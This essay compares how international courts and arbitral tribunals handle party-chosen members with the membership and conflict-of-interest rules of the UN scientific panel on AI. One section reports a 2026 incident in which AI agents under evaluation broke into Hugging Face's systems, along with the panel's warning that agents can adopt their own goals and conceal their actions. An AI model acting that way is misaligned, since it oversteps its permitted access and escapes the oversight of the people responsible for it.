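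The International Court of Justice (2016) held that a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain had not attended, and the statement did not specifically mention British conduct. Half the judges thought this was not enough, and President Abraham's casting vote upheld Britain's objection that no dispute existed.

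Christopher Greenwood, the British judge, voted for Britain, and Mohammed Bedjaoui, whom the Marshall Islands had chosen as judge ad hoc, voted against it. If neither had sat, the vote would have been seven to seven, and Abraham would still have decided it for Britain with his casting vote.

The case is therefore a useful test of the proposal that national judges should step aside. Kirchmair reads the Statute to mean that if Greenwood had withdrawn, the Marshall Islands would also have lost its judge ad hoc, leaving seven votes on each side. Dannenbaum reads it to mean that Britain could have named a replacement, who would probably have voted as Greenwood did. Britain's objection would have succeeded under either reading, and would have failed only if Greenwood had left without being replaced and Bedjaoui had stayed.

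Even then, the case might not have gone much further. The Court also voted, by nine to seven, that it could not proceed to the merits, so at least one judge who had rejected Britain's first objection still thought the case should end. Britain had raised four other objections that the Court did not need to decide.

The Marshall Islands lost parallel cases against India and Pakistan by nine votes to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. The case against Britain was closer because Vice-President Yusuf, whom neither party had chosen, found that the evidence showed a dispute with Britain but not with India or Pakistan.

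The next table shows how each vote would have come out without one or both of the parties' judges, if the other judges had voted as they did. The applicants' votes come first.

| Vote | As cast | Without the applicants' judge | Without the respondent's judge | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South West Africa, 1962 | 8–7, applicants win | 7–7, President for South Africa | 8–6, applicants win | 7–6, applicants win |
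| South West Africa, 1966 | 7–7, President for South Africa | 6–7, South Africa wins | 7–6, applicants win | 6–6, President for South Africa |
| Marshall Islands, 2016 | 8–8, President for Britain | 7–8, Britain wins | 8–7, applicant wins | 7–7, President for Britain |

Removing both judges changes none of the three results, but removing only the winning side's judge reverses all three. This is good evidence for Schwebel's argument from equality. If one side has a reliable vote, the other side needs one too, even on a large bench.

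But these votes are extreme cases, and Donoghue was right about ordinary ones. Venzke lists only four even splits at the ICJ up to 2016, one of them in an advisory opinion. If judges voted by coin toss, a bench of fourteen would tie about one time in five. One judge can also decide a vote that isn't tied, as in the eight-to-seven ruling of 1962, but the Court agrees often enough that a loyal vote probably raises a side's chance of winning by well under ten percentage points in most cases.

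### Influence over reasons and damages

A member can also change what a tribunal decides without changing who wins. Deliberations are secret, so the evidence comes mostly from separate opinions and from people who took part in them or were close to the process.

Separate opinions give some idea of which judges were content with the reasons. In the Marshall Islands case, fourteen of the sixteen judges wrote separately, according to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016). Greenwood was one of the two who did not. Bedjaoui's disagreements are public, but an outsider cannot tell whether Greenwood got the text changed in Britain's favour or simply agreed with it.

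In *Separate Opinion of Judge Van Wyk* (1966), Van Wyk agreed with the judgment and its reasons. He also accepted that a court should normally stop once it has found a fundamental ground for dismissing a claim, but he thought at least one judge should deal with the further grounds, and he did so himself. South Africa therefore got an opinion on arguments the judgment had not addressed, but the court did not adopt them.

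Damages leave more room for bargaining because the amount can be adjusted gradually. Suppose that, on a tribunal of three, the investor's appointee would award $100 million, the state's appointee nothing and the presiding arbitrator $60 million. An award needs two signatures. If either appointee might sign, the presiding arbitrator can turn to one when the other demands too much, and so stay near $60 million. If the state's appointee always dissents, the presiding arbitrator needs the investor's appointee to sign, and that appointee can hold out for, say, $75 million. In this example the state would do better with an appointee willing to compromise than with a completely loyal one.

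In Kashani's chamber of the Iran–United States tribunal, the same voting problem pressed the American member to sign an award he thought was wrong. American claimants needed awards to get paid, so a deadlock would have hurt them more than Iran. His opinion is direct testimony that the voting rule affected what he signed, though it does not show how much money changed hands as a result. Robert Smit, a practitioner, suggests that the losing side's appointee may make a similar bargain by trading a signature for lower damages, but he does not measure how often this happens.

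### Leaks

A member can help his side by telling it how the deliberations are going, which a count of votes would not reveal. The recordings from the Croatia–Slovenia arbitration prove that Slovenia's appointee did this, but they do not prove that he changed anyone's mind. Both sides' appointees left before the award, so the case cannot show what the original five arbitrators would have decided.

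Leaks also weaken the argument that partisan members cancel each other out. Two members who each vote for the party that appointed them offset each other, but a leak by one is balanced only if the other leaks too, and then neither party gets the secret deliberation it was promised.

### The wish for a unanimous award

A presiding arbitrator with the deciding vote may still want everyone to sign, since a unanimous award is harder for the loser to attack. The best-documented dispute about this concerns the boundary between Venezuela and British Guiana, now Guyana. The tribunal that drew it in 1899 had two British members, two American judges in the seats reserved for Venezuela, and a Russian president, Friedrich Martens. Martens could form a majority with either pair.

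The award was unanimous, as Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasises in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899*. It gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco and Britain most of the rest. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*, Venezuela accepted the award for six decades, then declared it void in 1962 on the basis of a memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, one of its lawyers in the arbitration. He wrote the memorandum in 1944, and it was published in 1949, after his death. Its main allegations, as Kaieteur News (2026) summarises them, were that Martens had pressed the American arbitrators and that the award was a political compromise.

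Guyana has asked the ICJ to confirm the award. At the hearings in May 2026, its lawyers called the memorandum hearsay, written long after the event. Philippe Sands added that even if accurate, it showed only a president seeking consensus by warning that a majority award would probably be less attractive. Christian Tams, for Venezuela, replied that Martens, the British arbitrator Lord Russell and Mallet-Prevost had all left accounts in October 1899, and that these agreed on how Martens had played the two pairs of arbitrators against each other. Demerara Waves reported both lawyers' arguments.

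Accounts from the same month are much better evidence than a memorandum written 45 years later, though each side's lawyers interpret them in their own way. As of 21 November 2026, the Court had not ruled or set a date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026).

Sands's version and Venezuela's differ on whether Martens did anything wrong. But even in Sands's version, arbitrators who disliked the award may have signed it to avoid a worse one. A study of voting would count the two Americans as ruling against Venezuela, but it would not show whether they thought Britain was right or were getting Venezuela the best terms they could.

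## Whether party choice secures consent and compliance

A party-chosen member who rarely changes the result may still be worth having if the parties would otherwise refuse to use the tribunal. Veeder believed that without the right to appoint there would have been no treaty in the *Alabama* case. The argument combines three claims: the right to choose a member persuades parties to accept a tribunal, keeps them involved once the case has begun, and makes them more likely to obey the decision.

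### What users of arbitration say

In Queen Mary University of London's *2012 International Arbitration Survey*, 76 per cent of respondents wanted each side to name one member of a three-member tribunal. Another 8 per cent wanted each side to pick from an exclusive list, 7 per cent preferred joint agreement, and 7 per cent wanted an institution to choose. The researchers concluded that the arbitration community generally disapproved of proposals to end party appointment.

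Of the 710 people who answered, 53 per cent were lawyers in private practice, 26 per cent were arbitrators and only 10 per cent were in-house counsel, who work for the companies that use arbitration. About 50 of the in-house counsel, or 71 per cent, supported party appointment, compared with 83 per cent of the private lawyers who advise on appointments.

Interviewees said that choosing arbitrators gave parties confidence in the tribunal, and that parties knew best what expertise a case required. Many also distrusted the institutions that would otherwise choose, because some of these seemed to draw on a small, static pool of arbitrators. An institution could address that complaint by widening its pool. Already, 27 per cent were content to let an institution choose the presiding arbitrator.

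Queen Mary University of London's *2020 QMUL-CCIAG Survey* (2020) is a better test of whether users would do without the right to choose. It asked investors about a proposed multilateral court whose full-time judges would replace arbitrators in claims against states. A group of corporate lawyers paid for the survey, and its members helped distribute it. The researchers used only the 86 responses from companies.

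All nine interviewees valued the right to select arbitrators, and 56 per cent of respondents opposed the court. But only 8 per cent, or about seven people, said they would be unlikely to use the court if they had no alternative. A further 20 per cent would probably avoid it if they had an alternative. Most of the others expected to use it.

These investors may have feared the other side's choice of arbitrators more than they valued their own. Sixty-four per cent thought that a compulsory list of arbitrators drawn up by states would damage their confidence in the system, compared with 56 per cent for a standing court of judges nominated by states. Investors could presumably choose an arbitrator from the list but not a judge on the court. The gap is about seven respondents, so this is weak evidence. Investors viewed lists from independent institutions much more favourably, with 47 per cent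 saying these would increase their confidence and 38 per cent saying they would reduce it.

The right to choose does not guarantee confidence either. According to ACC Docket's *Meeting in the Middle*, 34.2 per cent of corporate counsel at Fortune 1000 companies in 2011 gave lack of confidence in the neutrals as a reason for avoiding arbitration in domestic disputes, down from 48.3 per cent in 1997.

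### Whether states make it a condition

A state offers arbitration in a treaty, and an investor usually accepts later by filing a claim. It is harder to tell whether states would make that offer without a say in choosing the arbitrators, and surveys offer little help. Government lawyers made up only 3 per cent of the 2,402 respondents to Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), or about 70 people.

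In the Gulf of Maine case, Canada and the United States made the composition of the bench a condition of using the ICJ. They agreed by treaty that either could take the dispute to arbitration if the court did not form the chamber they wanted. This is better evidence than a survey because the two governments had already agreed on an alternative. But they wanted influence over the whole chamber, which is more than the right to choose one judge.

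States have also accepted bodies that do not let them choose a member for each dispute, including the African Court, the WTO's panels and the standing investment court agreed by the European Union and Canada. Governments still control who joins these bodies, so their acceptance does not show that states would accept having no say over membership.

States often consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction long before a dispute arises. Israel and South Africa joined the Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about it, decades before their case over Gaza. The prospect of choosing a judge ad hoc probably had little to do with their decisions to join.

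### The seat China left empty

The South China Sea arbitration is an example of a state refusing to choose an arbitrator. On 22 January 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, challenging China's maritime claims and its conduct around several reefs. Four weeks later China returned the documents and said it would "neither accept nor participate in" the case.

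Under the Convention's arbitration rules, each side names one of five arbitrators and the two sides agree on the other three. If a party does not cooperate, the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court, makes the missing appointments. The Philippines appointed Rüdiger Wolfrum of Germany. China appointed nobody, so the President, Shunji Yanai, appointed Stanislaw Pawlak of Poland in its place. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) records that Yanai also appointed the other three. By not cooperating, China gave up its choice of one arbitrator and its say in choosing three more.

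China did not choose Pawlak as an arbitrator in the Philippines-China arbitration, and he did not represent it, although Opinio Juris' *Game On! ITLOS President Appoints Final 3 Members of Philippines-China Tribunal* (2013) quoted a report that he would "represent China". In July 2016 he joined a unanimous award that rejected China's claim to historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line".

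China had not chosen a member of the tribunal, but it still put its case. It published a position paper in December 2014 arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over territory, which the Convention does not cover. Its ambassador to the Netherlands also wrote to each arbitrator. The tribunal treated these communications as an objection to its jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on the question.

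The arbitrators also had to satisfy themselves that the Philippines' claims were sound in fact and law. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016) reports that they questioned the Philippines, appointed technical experts and obtained historical records from British and French archives. They did some of the testing that Rogers expects of the other side's appointee, but nobody can know which objections a Chinese appointee would have raised in private.

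China does not object to choosing arbitrators in general. The headline of IAReporter's *New arbitrator is selected by China, following departure of its former nominee* refers to another case, in which China appointed Judge Peter Tomka and then replaced him. In the South China Sea case, China rejected the tribunal's authority over the dispute, and the right to choose a member did not answer that objection. China's absence also left Yanai to appoint most of the tribunal, which Chinese officials later attacked on the ground that he was Japanese.

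### Objecting and still choosing a judge

Other states have denied a court's jurisdiction and still chosen a judge. South Africa chose van Wyk in the 1960s, lost its objection to jurisdiction by a single vote and went on to argue the merits. This is fair evidence that choosing a judge keeps a state in the case, but the close vote gave South Africa good reason to continue anyway.

South Africa also took part without a chosen judge in the 1971 advisory proceedings on Namibia. The Court refused it a judge ad hoc, but its lawyers still appeared at the hearings a few weeks later. South Africa then rejected the Court's opinion.

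A state that chooses a judge has not necessarily accepted the court. Van Wyk, the judge South Africa chose, voted against jurisdiction, so the right to choose a judge also gave South Africa a vote for ending the case.

In its border dispute with Guyana, Venezuela at first stayed away from the ICJ and had no judge ad hoc when the Court upheld its jurisdiction in December 2020. It later returned with a further objection and chose Philippe Couvreur, a Belgian who had been the Court's Registrar, as judge ad hoc. Its lawyers argued the case in May 2026, but Venezuela still rejects the Court's authority over the border. It could have chosen a judge from the start, so the right to choose one can't alone explain why it came back.

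Powerful states have refused to take part in cases even with a compatriot on the bench. France refused to appear when Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in 1973, although the French judge André Gros was sitting. The United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua brought against it, although the American judge Stephen Schwebel was sitting. Both men were elected judges, but each gave his government a vote and someone who understood its position, which is most of what a judge ad hoc would have offered.

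### Whether losing parties obey

In the 2025 survey, researchers asked how often the losing side in an arbitration complied voluntarily. The table groups the two lowest of the five possible answers together, and the two highest together.

| Type of award and debtor | Never or rarely | Sometimes | Often or almost always |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSID award against a state | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| Other award against a state or state entity | 25% | 43% | 33% |
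| Other award against a company or individual | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| Consent award | 8% | 20% | 71% |

A consent award records a settlement that the parties reached themselves. Parties can usually choose arbitrators in all four situations, so this right probably doesn't explain why the answers differ so much. Agreeing on the result seems to matter more than helping to form the tribunal, although parties who settle are probably more willing to pay in the first place.

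The table records impressions of compliance rather than actual payments. Queen Mary University of London and White & Case warn that some interviewees answered from perception rather than experience, and that one refusal to pay could colour a person's whole view. Actual compliance may be higher than the table suggests.

States that chose a judge at the ICJ have sometimes complied after losing and sometimes not. Albania had a judge ad hoc in the Corfu Channel case but left the compensation it owed Britain unpaid for more than forty years. Libya chose José Sette-Camara, a Brazilian, in its dispute with Chad over the Aouzou strip. In 1994 the Court ruled for Chad by sixteen votes to one. Sette-Camara cast the only dissenting vote, but Libya still withdrew its forces within four months.

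In a 2004 book on compliance with the ICJ's decisions, Constanze Schulte found a generally good record for final judgments and a much poorer one for orders on urgent measures. States have the right to choose a judge for both, so that right does not explain the difference. Urgent orders often come in the middle of a conflict, and until 2001 the Court had not settled whether they were binding.

Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in 2005 that international tribunals work better when their members depend on the states that appoint them, as arbitrators do. They treated Europe's courts as exceptions because European states were unusually integrated. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year that independent courts could be effective, and they gave more weight to the evidence from Europe's courts. Both sides had to compare institutions that differ in many ways besides how much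 their members depend on states.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is the clearest example of a court that states usually obey without choosing judges for their own cases. It has a judge from every member state but no judges ad hoc, and a state cannot object to a bench for lacking a judge of its nationality. But this compliance may have other causes. National courts apply EU law every day, and the European Commission can ask the Court to fine a state that ignores a ruling. When Poland refused to pay a daily fine over its disciplinary system for judges, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The ICJ has no comparable way to collect money from a state.

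The Inter-American Court of Human Rights seems to offer a cleaner comparison, because from 2010 it no longer let states choose a judge in cases brought by individuals. The court and the treaty stayed the same, so if choosing a judge makes states more likely to comply, compliance should have fallen after the change.

But the Court supervises each judgment until the state has carried out every order, which can take many years, so states have had longer to comply with older judgments. The new rules also removed elected judges from cases against their own countries, so either change could explain a fall in compliance. Compliance also depends on what the Court orders, since a state can pay a victim's family more easily than it can prosecute its own soldiers. A court that ordered more prosecutions after 2010 would probably see less compliance even if states still chose judges.

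States have also withdrawn from the American Convention both before and after respondent states lost the right to choose a judge. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew in 1999, before the change, mainly because of a dispute over the death penalty. Venezuela withdrew in 2013, after the change.

### What evidence would settle the matter

To test whether party choice improves compliance, researchers would need similar cases that differed only in who chose the members. They could not just compare tribunals that the parties formed with those in which an outside authority had to fill a seat, because a party that refuses to appoint anyone, as China did in the South China Sea arbitration, has often already decided to reject the result.

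An arbitral institution could run a fairer test by randomly assigning cases, with the parties' agreement, so that in some each side chose an arbitrator and in others the institution chose all three. Researchers would record which parties stayed in the case and which paid without a court order. In a third group, each side would choose an arbitrator who wasn't told which side had chosen them. This would show whether parties value the choice itself or the hope that their arbitrator will be grateful.

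The test would need many cases. If 70 per cent of losing parties paid when the institution chose the arbitrators and 80 per cent paid when the parties chose them, researchers would need about 290 cases in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The two studies of ICJ voting from 1946 to 2016 together covered only 74 disputes, and in some of those the loser had nothing to carry out. Arbitration could supply enough cases, but its results might not apply to governments in a border dispute.

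A trial of this kind could not test the first claim, that party choice secures consent, because everyone in it would already have agreed to arbitrate. For states, the best evidence would be treaty negotiation records, which may show who refused to sign and over which clause. The strongest examples so far are the great powers' refusal in 1920 to let their own judges stand aside and the condition that Canada and the United States set in the Gulf of Maine case. In both, the states that insisted on a say could easily have settled their disputes elsewhere.

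## Nationality and interest rules in today's AI assessment bodies

When governments negotiated a United Nations body to assess AI in 2025, they disagreed about how much influence to keep for themselves. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating the experts and a loose link through which states could guide the body's procedures, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. Richer states opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to stop large technology companies from influencing the experts.

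The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. It publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs on particular topics. It cannot make rules or bind anyone, so its members have much less power than judges. But most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, as the panel noted in its first report (2026), and their governments may have little besides its work to rely on.

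### The rules in resolution 79/325

The Panel's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325. It provides for forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two can have the same nationality or affiliation.

No state has a right to a seat. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends forty names to the General Assembly, giving "due consideration to nominations from Member States", but can leave a government's nominee off the list. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN's account does not give the number of successful candidates who had a government's backing, so it is hard to tell how much the nominations counted.

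Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. The UN system is the only employer the resolution rules out, so civil servants and employees of AI companies can serve.

The resolution does not specify who receives the disclosures or whether they will be published. It has no procedure for challenging a member, no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion, and no provision for who decides such questions. In arbitration, the other side can use a disclosure to challenge an arbitrator within a fixed time. Article 24 of the ICJ's Statute is vague about when a judge should withdraw, but it gives the Court the final decision.

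According to Oweke, the vagueness arose because governments could not agree on detailed principles. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, a plenary of all the member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. On the AI Panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who come from among the forty members, have to write the rules for themselves and their colleagues. ICSID has a similar weakness, since its arbitrators usually rule on challenges to members of their own tribunals.

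### The appointment vote

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the forty names in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the result as 117 to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

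The United States objected to the Panel's existence, so including two Americans on the list, the most any country could have, did not address the objection. China took a similar position in the South China Sea arbitration. The American vote matters more than the vote count suggests because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the resolution gives the Panel no power to demand information from them.

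Ukraine supported the Panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. This was presumably Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, who chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. Ukraine's abstention seems likely to be connected to him, though Digital Watch does not link the two directly.

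The Assembly voted on the forty appointments together, so Ukraine could not oppose one member without opposing the other thirty-nine. At the ICJ, a state that objects to its opponent's judge ad hoc can get a decision on that judge.

### Passports and employers

The Panel's forty members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. By Oweke's count, four of the forty work mainly for big American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* suggests he meant Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

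The Panel lists Tadesse as Ethiopian, Barral as French, Nickel as German and Savarese as Italian, so none of them counts towards the American limit, which two university professors fill. The limit on affiliations does not exclude them either, because each works for a different company. Another four members, from Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, teach at American universities. At least ten of the forty members therefore work mainly for American companies or universities, though only two count as American.

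The drafters of 1920 worried about a judge's allegiance to a country, and nationality was a fair way to measure it when most candidates had served their own governments. For someone who builds AI systems, a salary and perhaps company shares may matter more than nationality.

There is still a good argument for having company employees on the Panel. Only a handful of organisations have trained the most capable models, and someone who works at one of them will know things about how developers build and test AI that a professor may not. Schwebel made a similar argument for national judges. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that colleagues may discount an explanation that suits the speaker's employer or country. The resolution lets the Panel consult outsiders informally, so a company's experts can share what they know without a seat.

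Other members have different ties. Román Orús of Spain co-founded the company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research institute, Zhejiang Lab. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The UN's short biographies mention these posts but do not systematically list shareholdings, grants or consulting work.

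### What the Panel has added

The Panel first met in March 2026. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

In June the co-chairs described the Panel's methods to the General Assembly. According to UN Transcripts' automatic record, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio said that members ranked seven working groups and chose the one where they could contribute most. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, which makes it harder to slant a chapter unnoticed. But members who choose groups by expertise will often work on the subject closest to their employer's business.

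The July report described a further safeguard. The members are United Nations "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They also come under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), a general code that predates the Panel by more than twenty years. The promise covers only part of independence. A Google employee could keep it and still hope that Google's products come out well.

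Neither the report's account of the Panel's independence nor the UN's FAQ mentions a recusal rule, a challenge procedure or anyone who would decide a challenge. The Panel may have agreed on such rules in private, but a government with a complaint cannot use them if it does not know about them.

Bias on the Panel would also be hard to measure the way researchers have measured it at the ICJ, because the Panel publishes no votes. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that the scientists had agreed across national lines with remarkable ease. She also admitted that when forty people have to agree, "you build toward the center", so the report would give the minimum level of their concern.

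A single loyal vote rarely changes the result on a bench of fifteen judges. But in a group that writes by consensus, one persistent member may be able to weaken a sentence without outvoting anyone, and no separate opinion will show readers what happened.

### Missing declarations and named donors

The first detailed criticism of these arrangements came on 8 July, within days of the report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that there were no declarations of individual members' interests, though they stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They asked the UN and its member states to have every Panel member's declaration published and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating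 the Panel.

They had similar doubts about the Panel's money. The report acknowledges contributions in cash and in kind from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not give the amounts or any conditions. Resolution 79/325 encourages governments, companies and foundations to support the Panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public". Publishing the donors' names arguably satisfies that wording, but it does not show whether a donor covered half the budget or a single meeting, and the first would have more leverage. The Panel clearly needs the money, since Bengio asked states at the June briefing to keep paying for in-person meetings.

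The UN's own staff could also influence the Panel. Oweke writes that governments did not want to put the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of supporting the Panel, because UN agencies compete over mandates on AI. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. The people who help draft and edit the Panel's texts report to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters, which partly addresses the concern.

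Full declarations would leave some of the criticism unanswered because here, as in arbitration, disclosure does little about convictions. Tucker and colleagues thought the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

They also pointed out that the report warns against developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A Panel with no company employees would have the same problem as long as companies produced so much of the evidence.

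### A brief about one company

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which assessed an incident at a named company. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's announcement, reported that stopping the incident did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable agents. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

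This was much closer to judging a case than a general review of research is. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it, so at least three members worked for companies with an interest in the result. It isn't obvious which way they would lean, because a competitor might gain from criticism of OpenAI but lose from criticism of training methods that the whole industry uses.

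The Panel did not say in its announcement whether any member had stood aside. The findings are severe enough to suggest that nobody softened them much, but only the members know what the earlier drafts contained.

At an event that day, a journalist asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral is a Google DeepMind executive, but her remark is weak evidence that her job had shaped her opinion, because Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for a company like it, also asked for a calmer discussion at the same event. A reader might otherwise suspect her of playing down the danger, especially since an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had given a similar warning.

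A more serious accusation followed on 25 September, in the British outlet Byline Times. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A body that requires its members to disclose conflicts will nearly always have some, so the word could refer to routine declarations or to an admission that something had gone wrong. Without the UN's own statement and its context, the headline does not establish that anyone improperly influenced the Panel's work.

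The allegation about donors would matter even if the UN had admitted nothing, because it describes an indirect tie, through people who fund both sides, that could easily be left out of a form covering only employers and shareholdings.

### How other bodies handle the same problem

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office, the regulator for general-purpose models, and can alert it to a model that poses a serious risk. The panel is therefore closer than the UN Panel to being a body that judges particular systems. Article 68 of the Act requires its experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which would seem to exclude the four UN Panel members who come from big American technology companies. Each expert must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must manage conflicts of interest.

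Implementing Regulation 2025/454 allows up to sixty experts, with no more than three from one country. Three in sixty is the same proportion as two in forty, so the two panels differ mainly in how they treat companies.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the safety of advanced AI, has advisers who openly represent countries. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and published the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate representatives to advise him on its content. Canada, for example, chose its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. The UK government also gives the advisers the task of promoting the findings in their own countries.

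These advisers resemble the non-voting assessors that the drafters considered in 1920, and everyone can openly acknowledge that governments helped choose them.

The UN Panel's task is to review existing research, so it may have to assess a report that Bengio, its co-chair, led. Resolution 79/325 has no rule on earlier involvement like Article 17 of the ICJ's Statute.

The IPCC has the longest experience with a formal conflict-of-interest policy, which it approved in 2011 and last amended in 2024 (IPCC, 2024). Its authors disclose their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel's findings need no such approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested letting an advisory council amend the text by a two-thirds majority.

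| Body | Members | Role of governments | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40, at most two per nationality or affiliation | Can nominate candidates; the General Assembly appoints | Disclosure required; no declarations published as of July 2026; no recusal rule in the resolution |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60, at most three per country | The European Commission selects the experts | Experts must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations |
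| Advisers to the International AI Safety Report | Nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Nominate the advisers | Advisers openly represent whoever nominated them |
| IPCC | 223 lead authors in one working group alone | Approve the reports | Confidential disclosure to a standing committee |

The IPCC's recent record suggests that a policy and a committee may not be enough. In March 2026 the committee reported finding no conflicts among the authors selected for the next assessment. The Guardian later examined the 223 lead authors who assess ways to reduce emissions and identified 20 cases of strong concern, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Eleven of the cases involved authors with links to Saudi Arabia.

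Diego Moya, who has worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco since 2022, is helping to write the IPCC's chapter on energy systems. The IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post. Kevin Elliott, a specialist in research ethics, thought a case like this would fall under the IPCC's policy.

The figure of 20 reflects the journalists' judgment, and a link to an oil company does not prove that an author distorted a chapter. But because the disclosures were confidential, readers had only the committee's assurance and, in Moya's case, an affiliation that did not reveal the link to Aramco. The UN Panel is more open in this respect, since its website shows that Barral works for Google DeepMind.

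## Which rules an AI risk assessment body could borrow and which it should reject

The UN Panel mainly reviews published research, but its brief on OpenAI's agents came close to a judgment on one company. A body that regularly assessed particular models would face more disputes about its members, because a bad finding could cost a developer sales and embarrass its government. Courts and arbitrators wrote their rules on such disputes for lawsuits. Assessing a model differs from deciding a lawsuit in ways that change the arguments for letting a party choose a member.

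### How assessment differs from a lawsuit

Schwebel's argument from equality is the best one for the judge ad hoc, but it depends on a dispute having two sides, as a lawsuit normally does. When a body assesses a model, the developer and its government are on one side, and often no particular party is on the other. If the developer's state chose a member, there would often be no opponent to choose another. The body could let the states that might suffer harm choose a second member, but they would have to agree on one person. A government that hopes to use the model cheaply and a government that fears cyberattacks may want very different people, so the equality argument here counts against letting interested states choose members.

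The assessed party also holds most of the evidence. A developer has the model, the training records and the results of its own tests. The same problem arose in a dispute between India and Pakistan under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which lets India build certain hydroelectric plants on rivers that flow into Pakistan, within limits on their design. In early 2026 an arbitral tribunal ordered India to hand over operating data from two existing plants. Aaj News' *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that India missed the deadline and that the tribunal noted India still held critical reservoir data.

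A party in that position can offer evidence in return for influence, so the argument that letting a party choose a member secures its cooperation is stronger for AI than for most lawsuits. The argument that a chosen member brings knowledge gains less strength, because a developer's engineers can hand over documents and answer questions without having a vote.

A court must usually decide whether a state broke the law, but assessors can estimate a probability, such as a one-in-three chance that a model would help someone build a weapon, and report any disagreement as a range. Rogers's case for genuine dissenters seems stronger here than in arbitration, since specialists who trained together may share a mistaken assumption about what their tests measure. But a good panel needs both members who suspect the danger is greater than their colleagues think and members who suspect it is smaller, and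 a developer would choose only the second kind.

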